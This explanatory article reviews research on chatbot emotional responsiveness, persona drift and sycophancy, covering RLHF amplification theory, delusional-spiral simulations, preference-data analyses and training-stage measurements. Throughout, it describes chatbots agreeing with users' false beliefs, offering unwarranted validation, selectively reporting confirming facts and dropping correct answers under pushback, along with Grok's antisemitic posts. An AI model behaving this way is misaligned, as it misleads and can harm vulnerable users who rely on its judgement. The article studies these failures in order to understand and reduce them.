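# How AI chatbots respond to emotion and how their persona shifts over long use

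## How a chatbot gets its manner, and three ways it can change

People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to write code and plan meals, and some also tell them about a divorce, a bad month at work or a friend who has stopped calling. When they do, the replies tend to become gentler and more personal, and sometimes the advice changes too. Emotional responsiveness means any change in tone, content or advice in response to the feelings a user expresses.

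Much of this is what anyone would want from a listener. It becomes a problem when sympathy for a feeling turns into agreement with a false belief. Over a long conversation, that can happen in steps too small for the user to notice. The origin of a chatbot's persona, the manner and apparent identity it shows at a given moment, helps explain why.

### From many voices to one

Chatbots of this kind run on large language models, which developers first train to predict how a piece of text continues. The result, called a base model, has no manner of its own. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model asked for the capital of France may reply with more quiz questions, because such questions often come in lists. If the same question appears in a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant, the most likely continuation is the answer.

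*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to keep track of the characters in a story. In the paper's example, an ex-colleague asks David for a reference for a job that David secretly wants himself. Continuing the story sensibly requires some idea of what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of what characters feel. Given a forum post by someone whose friend has gone silent, a base model might continue with a kind reply or a sneer, since forums contain plenty of both.

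Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes one voice the default. This assistant persona is helpful, polite and usually even-tempered. Marks and his co-authors argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the base model could already simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. As part of their evidence, they cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to make worse decisions when it did. Since no developer would want this, they think the model is probably predicting how a person in that position would react. But some of the warmth in chatbots is deliberate, and Anthropic acknowledges in *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, that it trains Claude to respond warmly.

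### Training on what people prefer

A well-known part of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person sees two or more responses to the same message and picks the one they like better. Developers collect many of these choices, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. The chatbot then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI published a version of this method in early 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Understanding AI, the company first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses.

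The comparisons used to train a reward model hold less information than one might expect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives. Every candidate may be wrong. If both candidate replies to a lonely user agree that nobody likes him, the rater still has to pick one, probably the kinder one, and that reply is recorded as the winner. The strength of a preference can also be lost. Some early projects let raters express it on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers reduced this to a win or loss before training the reward model. A narrow win for a pleasant tone would then count as much as a decisive win for accuracy.

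Even so, human ratings may not be what made a chatbot over-agreeable, because RLHF is only one part of its training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists two others, training on curated conversations and training against a written specification of good behaviour, and finds that the whole process ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. Since Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic has also used "character training", which aims at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, according to the company's own account in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. Training can also produce traits by accident. Sharan Maiya, who led an open-source version of character training, told Understanding AI that even a model trained further on mathematics alone probably picks up the persona of someone good at mathematics, along with whatever else goes with that.

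### How each response depends on the conversation so far

Once a company releases a model, its weights do not normally change while a person chats with it, but the text it works from does. The model produces each response from its context window, the text it can take into account at that moment. This usually includes the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the user's messages so far and the chatbot's earlier replies. By the user's sixtieth message, the conversation contains sixty user messages and fifty-nine replies. A user may feel that the chatbot has got to know them over an evening, but the model is the same as at the start and has much more text to work from.

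Those fifty-nine replies affect the next one because a model trained to continue text tends to continue its own part in the same vein. One reply that affirms a false belief therefore makes further ones more likely. Understanding AI uses this to explain persona drift, the movement away from a default or assigned persona during a conversation. At the start of a session, nothing in the text contradicts the assistant persona, but text added later may.

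Pressing a thumbs-up button does not immediately change the model either. According to Lambert, companies differ in how they use this feedback, which may help train future models or may only be used to compare existing ones. In both cases, the user keeps talking to the same model until the company releases a new one.

### Three sources of change that feel the same

If a chatbot has grown more affectionate since last month, or has begun to agree with everything, the cause could be the conversation, stored information or a decision by the company. These causes look alike to the user.

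Adaptation within one conversation is the process just described, in which the responses shift as the text grows. A new conversation starts without that text.

Persistent memory carries information across that break. The product stores notes about a user and adds them to the model's context window in later conversations. This is often useful. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that when someone asks for a marketing plan, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to fill in the names of their three restaurants from earlier conversations. But while some notes record facts, such as "The user is vegetarian," others may record interpretations. "The user's friends have abandoned her" may be a conclusion drawn on one bad evening, and the model would see it in a later conversation without knowing what happened that evening.

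The company can also replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight. In January 2023, OpenAI changed the opening of ChatGPT's system prompt to address the model as "ChatGPT" instead of describing a nameless "Assistant". *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively sycophantic, against the company's own published rules.

These sources can also act together. In July 2025 the @grok account on X, which runs on xAI's model Grok, began posting antisemitic comments. xAI blamed an unauthorized update that had added instructions, including one to "keep it engaging". The behaviour then got worse over about 16 hours. Understanding AI suggests this happened because the account had access to a live feed of users' posts, so reactions to its worst comments could enter its context. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same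 way. If that explanation is right, the new instructions started the episode and the growing context made it worse.

A user can tell these sources apart with repeated tests. Drift within a conversation should disappear in a fresh one with memory switched off. If the odd manner persists in fresh conversations but disappears once memory is off, stored notes are the likely cause. If a new account with no history gets a noticeably different reply than the same message got last month, the company has probably changed something. One attempt proves little because a chatbot can give different answers to identical messages.

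### Tone and judgement

Whether any of these changes is a problem depends on whether it affects the chatbot's tone or its judgement. Tone is how a response sounds, such as formal or chatty, brisk or tender, while judgement is what the response treats as true and what it recommends. OpenAI drew roughly this line in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that style should suit the individual user, but kept a firmer expectation of objectivity. A user may ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not supply one merely because the user seems to want to hear it. For example, someone who once mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both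 sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave this way.

The line is sometimes hard to draw. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that the retired "style" guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz does not consider matters of style. The complaint has some merit, because concern for a person in trouble affects what a chatbot asks and therefore what it advises. Still, most cases are clear enough for the distinction to be useful, and it separates two things that users may both experience as support.

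Validation means acknowledging or approving what a user feels, believes or does, and it can be warranted. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts justify correction or doubt.

In an invented example, a user writes that a close friend, Dana, has not answered for four days, and that this proves everyone hates them. At message 1, a sound reply might validate the hurt without endorsing the inference: "Four days of silence from a close friend hurts. It doesn't show that everyone hates you, or even that Dana does. Has she gone quiet like this before?"

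Now the user makes the same claim at message 60, after an evening of talk about a breakup, weeks of poor sleep and a sister who keeps ringing. Dana still has not answered, and there is no other news of her. The chatbot might reply, "I'm so sorry tonight is this hard, on top of the month you've had. I still don't think Dana's silence can tell you how everyone feels about you. Your sister has rung twice this week. Could you call her before bed?" This reply is much warmer than the one at message 1 and draws on what the user has confided, but the chatbot judges Dana's silence the same way. The sister's calls, which it did not know about at the start, give it another reason to doubt the claim.

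The chatbot could instead reply at message 60, "You're seeing it clearly now. After everything you gave these people, they've shown you who they are. You don't owe any of them another message." This reply is also warm, and the user might well like it better, but it treats the user's belief as true. It takes one person's silence as a judgment by everyone and advises cutting people off on that basis. Someone grading the two replies only for kindness could easily give them the same score.

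Any of the three sources could have produced the second reply. The chatbot may have grown more agreeable over the previous fifty-nine answers, it may have drawn on a stored note that the user's friends are cruel, or the company may have released a new model that morning.

Cheerful reassurance can fail in the same way as agreement, because "I'm sure Dana loves you" has no more support than "everyone hates you". The chatbot's judgement should still change when the facts do. If the user reports at message 40 that Dana has written to end the friendship, a reply at message 60 should accept that this friend is gone but still doubt that everyone hates the user. If the user hints at suicide, the advice should change at once. Throughout the conversation, the chatbot should require the same amount of evidence for a conclusion, and it should not treat the user's repetition or misery as evidence about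 Dana.

### Three tests of stable character

Stable character means that values and judgement stay the same across moods, topics and conversations, though tone can vary. This definition is of little use unless someone can check whether it is met, and the friend's silence suggests three ways to check.

**Judgement stays the same while tone varies.** A user puts the same claim, on the same facts, to a chatbot calmly and then in tears, early in a conversation and late. The chatbot's assessment of what Dana's silence shows should stay the same, however much the wording of its replies changes. This is the most direct of the three tests, and it detects a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user feels most strongly at the time.

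**The manner recovers when the topic changes.** After message 60, the user asks for help with a spreadsheet formula. A kind word about the evening would be natural. But if the reply keeps the intimate tone of the past hour, or praises an obviously broken formula, the earlier conversation is still shaping the persona, though the new task gives no reason for it. A chatbot could pass the first test by staying accurate about Dana and still fail this one by becoming a poor critic of everything else.

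**The same standard applies in a new conversation.** The user comes back the next day and describes a quarrel with a colleague. With memory on, the reply may fairly take account of the breakup and the bad sleep, but it should weigh the colleague's side as carefully as it would for a stranger who gave the same account. According to Clubic, OpenAI sets a similar standard in its Model Spec, that a user should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization. A user can check this by running the same request with memory on and off and comparing the substance of the answers.

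All three tests measure consistency, so a chatbot can pass them while behaving badly. It would pass if it gave every distressed user the same curt lecture, or if it held a fixed but mistaken view of when friends can be trusted. Two successive versions of a model could also each pass all three tests and still give the same lonely user different advice. To detect such a change, someone would have to repeat the tests after each release and compare the new answers with the old ones.

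## What theory predicts about approval training and the loop with a user

Training can turn raters' slight preference for replies that agree with the user into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF has this effect and when it has the opposite one. Their theorem covers only training. Other theorists assume a chatbot that already leans towards agreement and calculate what happens to the beliefs of someone who keeps talking to it.

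### How training multiplies agreement

RLHF pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring responses but also penalises it for straying too far from the model it started as. A number called beta sets the balance, and a higher beta means a harder push for reward. For each prompt, the best trade-off has an exact form:

new probability of a response = base probability × exp(beta × reward) ÷ Z

The base probability is how likely the response was before RLHF began, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula shifts probability towards responses that score well, but a response that the starting model would never have given still has a probability of zero.

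Shapira and his co-authors apply this to one trait, agreement with a false belief the user has expressed or implied. They prove that agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the weight exp(beta × reward) across the starting model's responses. If every response either agrees or does not, agreement becomes more common when the agreeing responses have a higher average weight than the others.

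Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with the user who believes that Dana's silence proves everyone hates them. Agreeing responses get a reward of 1, and all others get a reward of 0 and therefore a weight of 1. At beta 1, an agreeing response has a weight of about 2.72, so the share of responses that agree rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70), or about 54%, where 0.82 is 0.3 × 2.72. At beta 2, the weight is about 7.39 and the share rises to 76%. If only 2% of responses agree at the start, the share rises to about 5% at beta 1 and 13% at beta 2. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual chatbot.

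So the starting share matters a good deal. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, training has almost nothing to amplify. That is reassuring for factual questions such as the capital of France, but less so for the Dana example, because a chatbot has no independent knowledge of what a user's friends feel, and its responses before approval training probably vary much more.

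### How raters' tastes enter the reward

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of raters preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. With no difference the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 1 it is 73%. So if raters choose agreement over correction 73% of the time, a reward model fitted to those choices scores agreement 1 point higher. The proportion of wins over many comparisons therefore reflects some of the strength of preference that a single choice doesn't record.

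The worked example therefore needs a strong bias, with raters favouring agreement by nearly three to one. But a weak bias can increase agreement just as much if training optimises more strongly. Raters who choose agreement 55% of the time produce a gap of only 0.2. At beta 1, agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At beta 5, it rises to 54%, the same as in the worked example.

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create this gap. The size of the wins and losses also matters. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so outrageous that it loses 99% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average score is slightly lower than a correction's, because losing almost every time implies a very low score.

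Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer a reply that endorses a mistake. The reply may feel more supportive even to a rater who does not share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions are common, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but if true, it would be a problem for any company that trains on its users' own thumbs-up clicks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of raters' choices in one of Anthropic's preference datasets, so some bias does exist.

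Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge to the correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a chatbot write several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from a larger pool of candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

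That is good evidence for the mechanism, and it counts against the idea that training on approval always makes chatbots more agreeable. On most of these prompts, optimising harder for reward should make a chatbot more likely to correct the user. But the questions came from trivia and general-knowledge benchmarks, and raters may well be more reluctant to favour a correction when the user is in tears.

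### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem about raters assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and the tilting formula assumes training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions. Raters also may not behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the raters' average bias favours agreement but the best-fitting reward favours correction.

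Even under ideal conditions, a harder push can reverse the effect. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while nine out of ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth is so good that it earns 5. Corrections earn less on average, and with a weak push (beta 0.2), agreement rises from 30% to 31%. With a stronger push (beta 1), the rare excellent correction has so much weight that agreement falls to about 7%. So a developer may not need to worry much about the average correction if they can get the starting model to produce even a few superb ones and raters to recognise them.

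The theorem also covers only the change that RLHF makes, not any agreement already present in the starting model. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list possible causes of sycophancy besides human ratings. A chatbot may treat a request for help with an idea as a request for evidence supporting the idea, or it may continue the conversation to fit what the user has already said. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) explains sycophancy as the rational behaviour of an agent with too simple a picture of what people want, but that account also relies on feedback that favours agreement.

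### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward by subtracting a fixed amount whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' average weights, divided by beta. In the worked example it is exactly 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary result of RLHF among all models that agree no more often than the starting model.

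The penalty leaves preferences within each group unchanged, which makes it attractive for emotional conversations. If raters prefer warm corrections to curt ones, a model trained with the penalty will still learn to correct warmly. In principle, this removes the reward for bad judgement while keeping the reward for a kind tone.

The penalty requires a detector that can tell, during training, when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. "After everything you gave these people, they've shown you who they are" endorses the user's belief about Dana without stating it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among candidate answers. The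 penalty also does not address the original 30%.

### What a rating of one reply misses

Even if raters had no bias towards agreement, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would object that raters judge replies to only one message at a time. Anderson and colleagues worry about harms such as growing dependence and hardening beliefs, which can build up over weeks through replies that each look fine. A rater who reads one comforting message about Dana cannot know that it is the fortieth that week, or that the user has stopped answering their sister.

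Waiting for the outcome does not solve this, because of the credit-assignment problem. If a user has lost touch with their friends after three months and two thousand replies, it is hard to tell which of those replies training should discourage. Feedback about such outcomes is also rare and noisy, while ratings of single replies are plentiful, so training relies on the ratings.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a small version of the problem by training shopping assistants on simulated ratings from a larger language model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated some assistants straight after the conversation and others after learning whether the purchase met its needs. Immediate ratings encouraged false claims, for example that a television had the 8K resolution the customer had asked for.

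The researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once people learned what they had bought, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first assistant but was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

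So a rating can miss harm that becomes obvious minutes later. It is harder to say whether the remedy would work for a friendship. A simulator can check a television's resolution against a list, but it would have to guess how Dana and the sister might behave over the coming months. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, drawn-out situations would need a more adaptive form of their method. Someone must also decide what is good for the user in the long run. Anderson and colleagues would leave much of that to users, through an optional mode that lets them choose how far the chatbot should challenge them and overrule it when it does.

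### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

A theory of effects that build up over a conversation has to include the user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a "Bayesian" user, one who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, to find out whether such a person could still end up dangerously sure of something false.

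The user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to belief. Someone 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
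3. The chatbot reports one fact. Some of the time it does so sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5, depending on whether it supports the claim. One report for the claim raises the user's confidence in it from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once reports for the claim outnumber reports against it by twelve, the user is over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

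The simulation covered 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common with a chatbot that was sycophantic 10% of the time, and occurred in half of all conversations with one that was always sycophantic. The simulated chatbot is not designed to persuade the user of anything. If the first few reports happen to favour the false claim, the user voices it more often and the chatbot supplies more support for it, which looks like new information but reflects the user's own opinion.

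To isolate the effect of this loop, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more general theorem for groups of people or machines that learn from each other's beliefs. If beliefs amplify themselves as they circulate, so that members unknowingly count the same evidence twice, at least one member will never settle on the truth.

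Batista and Griffiths reach a related result with a model in which the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right. Averaged over many users, beliefs move neither towards the truth nor away from it, but each user grows more certain of their first guess. Even users who guessed correctly become surer without having learned anything.

### Why true statements do not break the loop

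In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced spirals, but they still became more frequent as sycophancy increased. The chatbot could report only true facts, but it could still choose which of its two facts to report.

A truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic can find a supporting fact 84% of the time when the user voices the true claim and 64% of the time when the user voices the false one. When the user is 50% confident in the true claim, most of what they hear supports it, and the typical user learns. But once their belief in the truth drops below about 29%, most of what they hear supports the falsehood. Starting from 50%, three reports in a row that support the falsehood are enough to push the user below that level, which happens in about 9% of conversations. An impartial chatbot would keep favouring the truth however low the user's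 belief fell.

In Dana's case, a chatbot could mention that Dana has still not replied and that another friend missed the user's birthday, but leave out the sister's two calls. Both statements would be true, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

Batista and Griffiths tested this kind of selection on 557 people, using an old puzzle in which players try to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with no special instructions about its examples. The second group's confidence rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while the random group's fell by 57 points,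 as it should when a guess keeps failing.

Players whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking did no worse than those who used the ordinary version, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery did. The experiment lasted about five minutes and the players had nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence of how firmly people hold beliefs about their own lives. It does show that ordinary chatbot behaviour can produce the selection that the theory assumes.

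### Why a warning helps less than it should

The simulated user's big mistake is assuming the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated another user who fully understands how the chatbot might flatter, but doesn't know how often it does. This user tries to work out the truth and the chatbot's reliability together. Spirals became much rarer, but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of responses were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. A sycophantic chatbot that stuck to the truth was harder to detect, and it caused more spirals with this user than one that invented facts.

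The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. If a user understands the chatbot correctly and starts from even odds, probability theory limits their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The dramatic results are for a user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases still matter when a product has a billion users. That is fair, but their settings are too arbitrary to estimate how many people are at risk.

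Real people seem to benefit less from a warning than the ideal user does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and rated it as less objective. But the warning did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

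An ideal Bayesian who trusts a source less gives its evidence less weight, but these participants apparently did not. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may come from participants feeling understood and cared for, which the warnings did not change. They did not test this explanation directly.

### Where real users differ from the model

The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot. That may be roughly true of someone who has stopped talking to everyone else, but *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that people normally form beliefs by talking to other people as well. Suppose we extend the model so that for every report from the truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot, the user hears one impartial fact of equal strength from elsewhere. The tipping point falls from 29% belief in the truth to about 8%. With two outside facts per report, it disappears, and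 the user tends back towards the truth from any starting point. By this reckoning, a chatbot that asks "Could you call your sister before bed?" is both comforting the user and bringing in evidence that it did not select.

Other assumptions may make the model's predictions too optimistic. It holds sycophancy constant, but a chatbot's earlier replies can make further agreement more likely. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, and the spiral develops faster. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds a liking for flattery and finds that opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

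The level of sycophancy in real chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues take a rough range of 50% to 70% from a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the benchmark used medical and mathematical questions, and that models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks out comforting or confirming facts in a conversation about a friend. Chat logs offer some support for a loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that influence in both directions between user and chatbot fitted the conversations of 19 affected users better than influence from the user alone.

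The model's largest omission for emotional conversations is emotion. The simulated user learns the same amount from a fact whether the chatbot states it coldly or tenderly, so in the model warmth is harmless and all the damage comes from which facts the chatbot reports or invents. If people give more weight to what a sympathetic listener tells them, a warm, sycophantic chatbot would be more dangerous than the model predicts, and a warm chatbot with sound judgement would be better placed than a cold one to talk someone out of a false belief.

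## What human ratings reward and when agreement appears in training

The best-known evidence that human approval makes chatbots sycophantic comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly at Anthropic, first showed that sycophancy was common in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked at what such feedback rewards.

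The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworkers consistently but modestly preferred responses that matched the user's views, and they also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

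Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. When they generated up to 32 responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen responses agreed with users' wrong answers less often. But during its actual reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave feedback that was increasingly biased towards work the user liked, and it repeated more of users' mistakes. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers suspected that earlier training had contributed too.

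In a further test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, although on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score, so the corrections were compared with unusually polished flattery. Even so, the result suggests that the way a chatbot words a correction strongly affects its score.

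### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A response can match a user's views because the user is right, and the analysis of HH-RLHF did not separate that case from flattery. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader that accounts for whether agreement was warranted.

The grader is an LLM that first labels the user's claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or an unverifiable personal experience. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In the Dana example, the grader should flag agreement that everyone hates the user, but not sympathy for the hurt. The grader matched the majority verdict of three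 human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

The team applied it to 41,783 interactions in which the user made at least one claim. These came from three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' responses; and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four responses. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

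| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

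Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was stronger when users made invalid moral claims, for instance by defending something plainly unfair they had done, than when they made true factual claims. Annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims.

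One possible reason is that people who vote in Chatbot Arena are judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that bias would be worst in that situation. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause. Higher stakes also had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

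"Everyone hates me" is probably closest to the category of unsupported claims about oneself. In Community Alignment, raters tended to prefer the less agreeable response to such claims, with a gap of −7.7%. The other two datasets had too few examples to measure a preference.

If most of the claims in a dataset are true, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, but a model trained on their choices may learn to agree whether or not a claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because they did not train any models on the human ratings.

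### What raters reward in personal advice

Requests for personal advice often contain no claim anyone could check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broader idea, social sycophancy, defined as excessive protection of a person's "face", the image of themselves they want others to accept. A chatbot can protect face by comforting the user, avoiding direct advice, or accepting the user's framing of the problem.

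In one study of open-ended requests for advice, 11 models offered emotional validation in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people. The models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also gave the models both sides of the same conflict, each told in the first person. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong, which is a misjudgement under any moral code that blames only one of them.

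In *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined whether preference data might encourage this. They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to suggest ways of coping where the situation called for action.

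In this sample, raters rewarded gentler wording but not worse advice. The test might have missed a small difference in substance, and it counted validation whether or not the user deserved it. These results therefore don't establish that preference data reward sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training a model on the preference for gentle wording may still affect its other behaviour.

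### Push and firmness

Preference data show what a model could learn from training, and testing the model at successive stages of training can show when it starts agreeing too much. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao and colleagues, tests 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five model lineages, each with a base model and at least one post-trained version.

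The researchers distinguish between how strongly a model initially favours its answer and how far a user's claim shifts that preference. Suppose a base model favours Canberra over Sydney as the capital of Australia by 1 on a logarithmic scale, which means it gives Canberra about 2.7 times the probability of Sydney. If the user adds "I think the answer is Sydney" and this shifts the preference by 2 towards Sydney, then Sydney leads by 1 and the model's answer changes.

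After post-training, the same model might start with Canberra ahead by 6, which makes it about 400 times as probable as the other answer. The user's sentence now cuts that lead by 3, but Canberra is still ahead, so the answer stays the same. Someone who counted only changed answers would call the post-trained model less sycophantic, even though the user's opinion moved it further. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Post-training multiplied the models' typical lead by between two and twenty.

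With this measure, the researchers found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models also gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor influenced them more than a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Post-training often widened these differences but rarely changed the ranking of sources. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both a base model and its post-trained version.

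Much of the effect came simply from the words being present. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. If the same holds in longer conversations, a user who keeps writing that everyone hates them may lead the model towards that conclusion without offering new evidence.

The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The three base models that the researchers could test this way mostly kept their answers when told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained checkpoint changed its answers more often than its base model did. The finished models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

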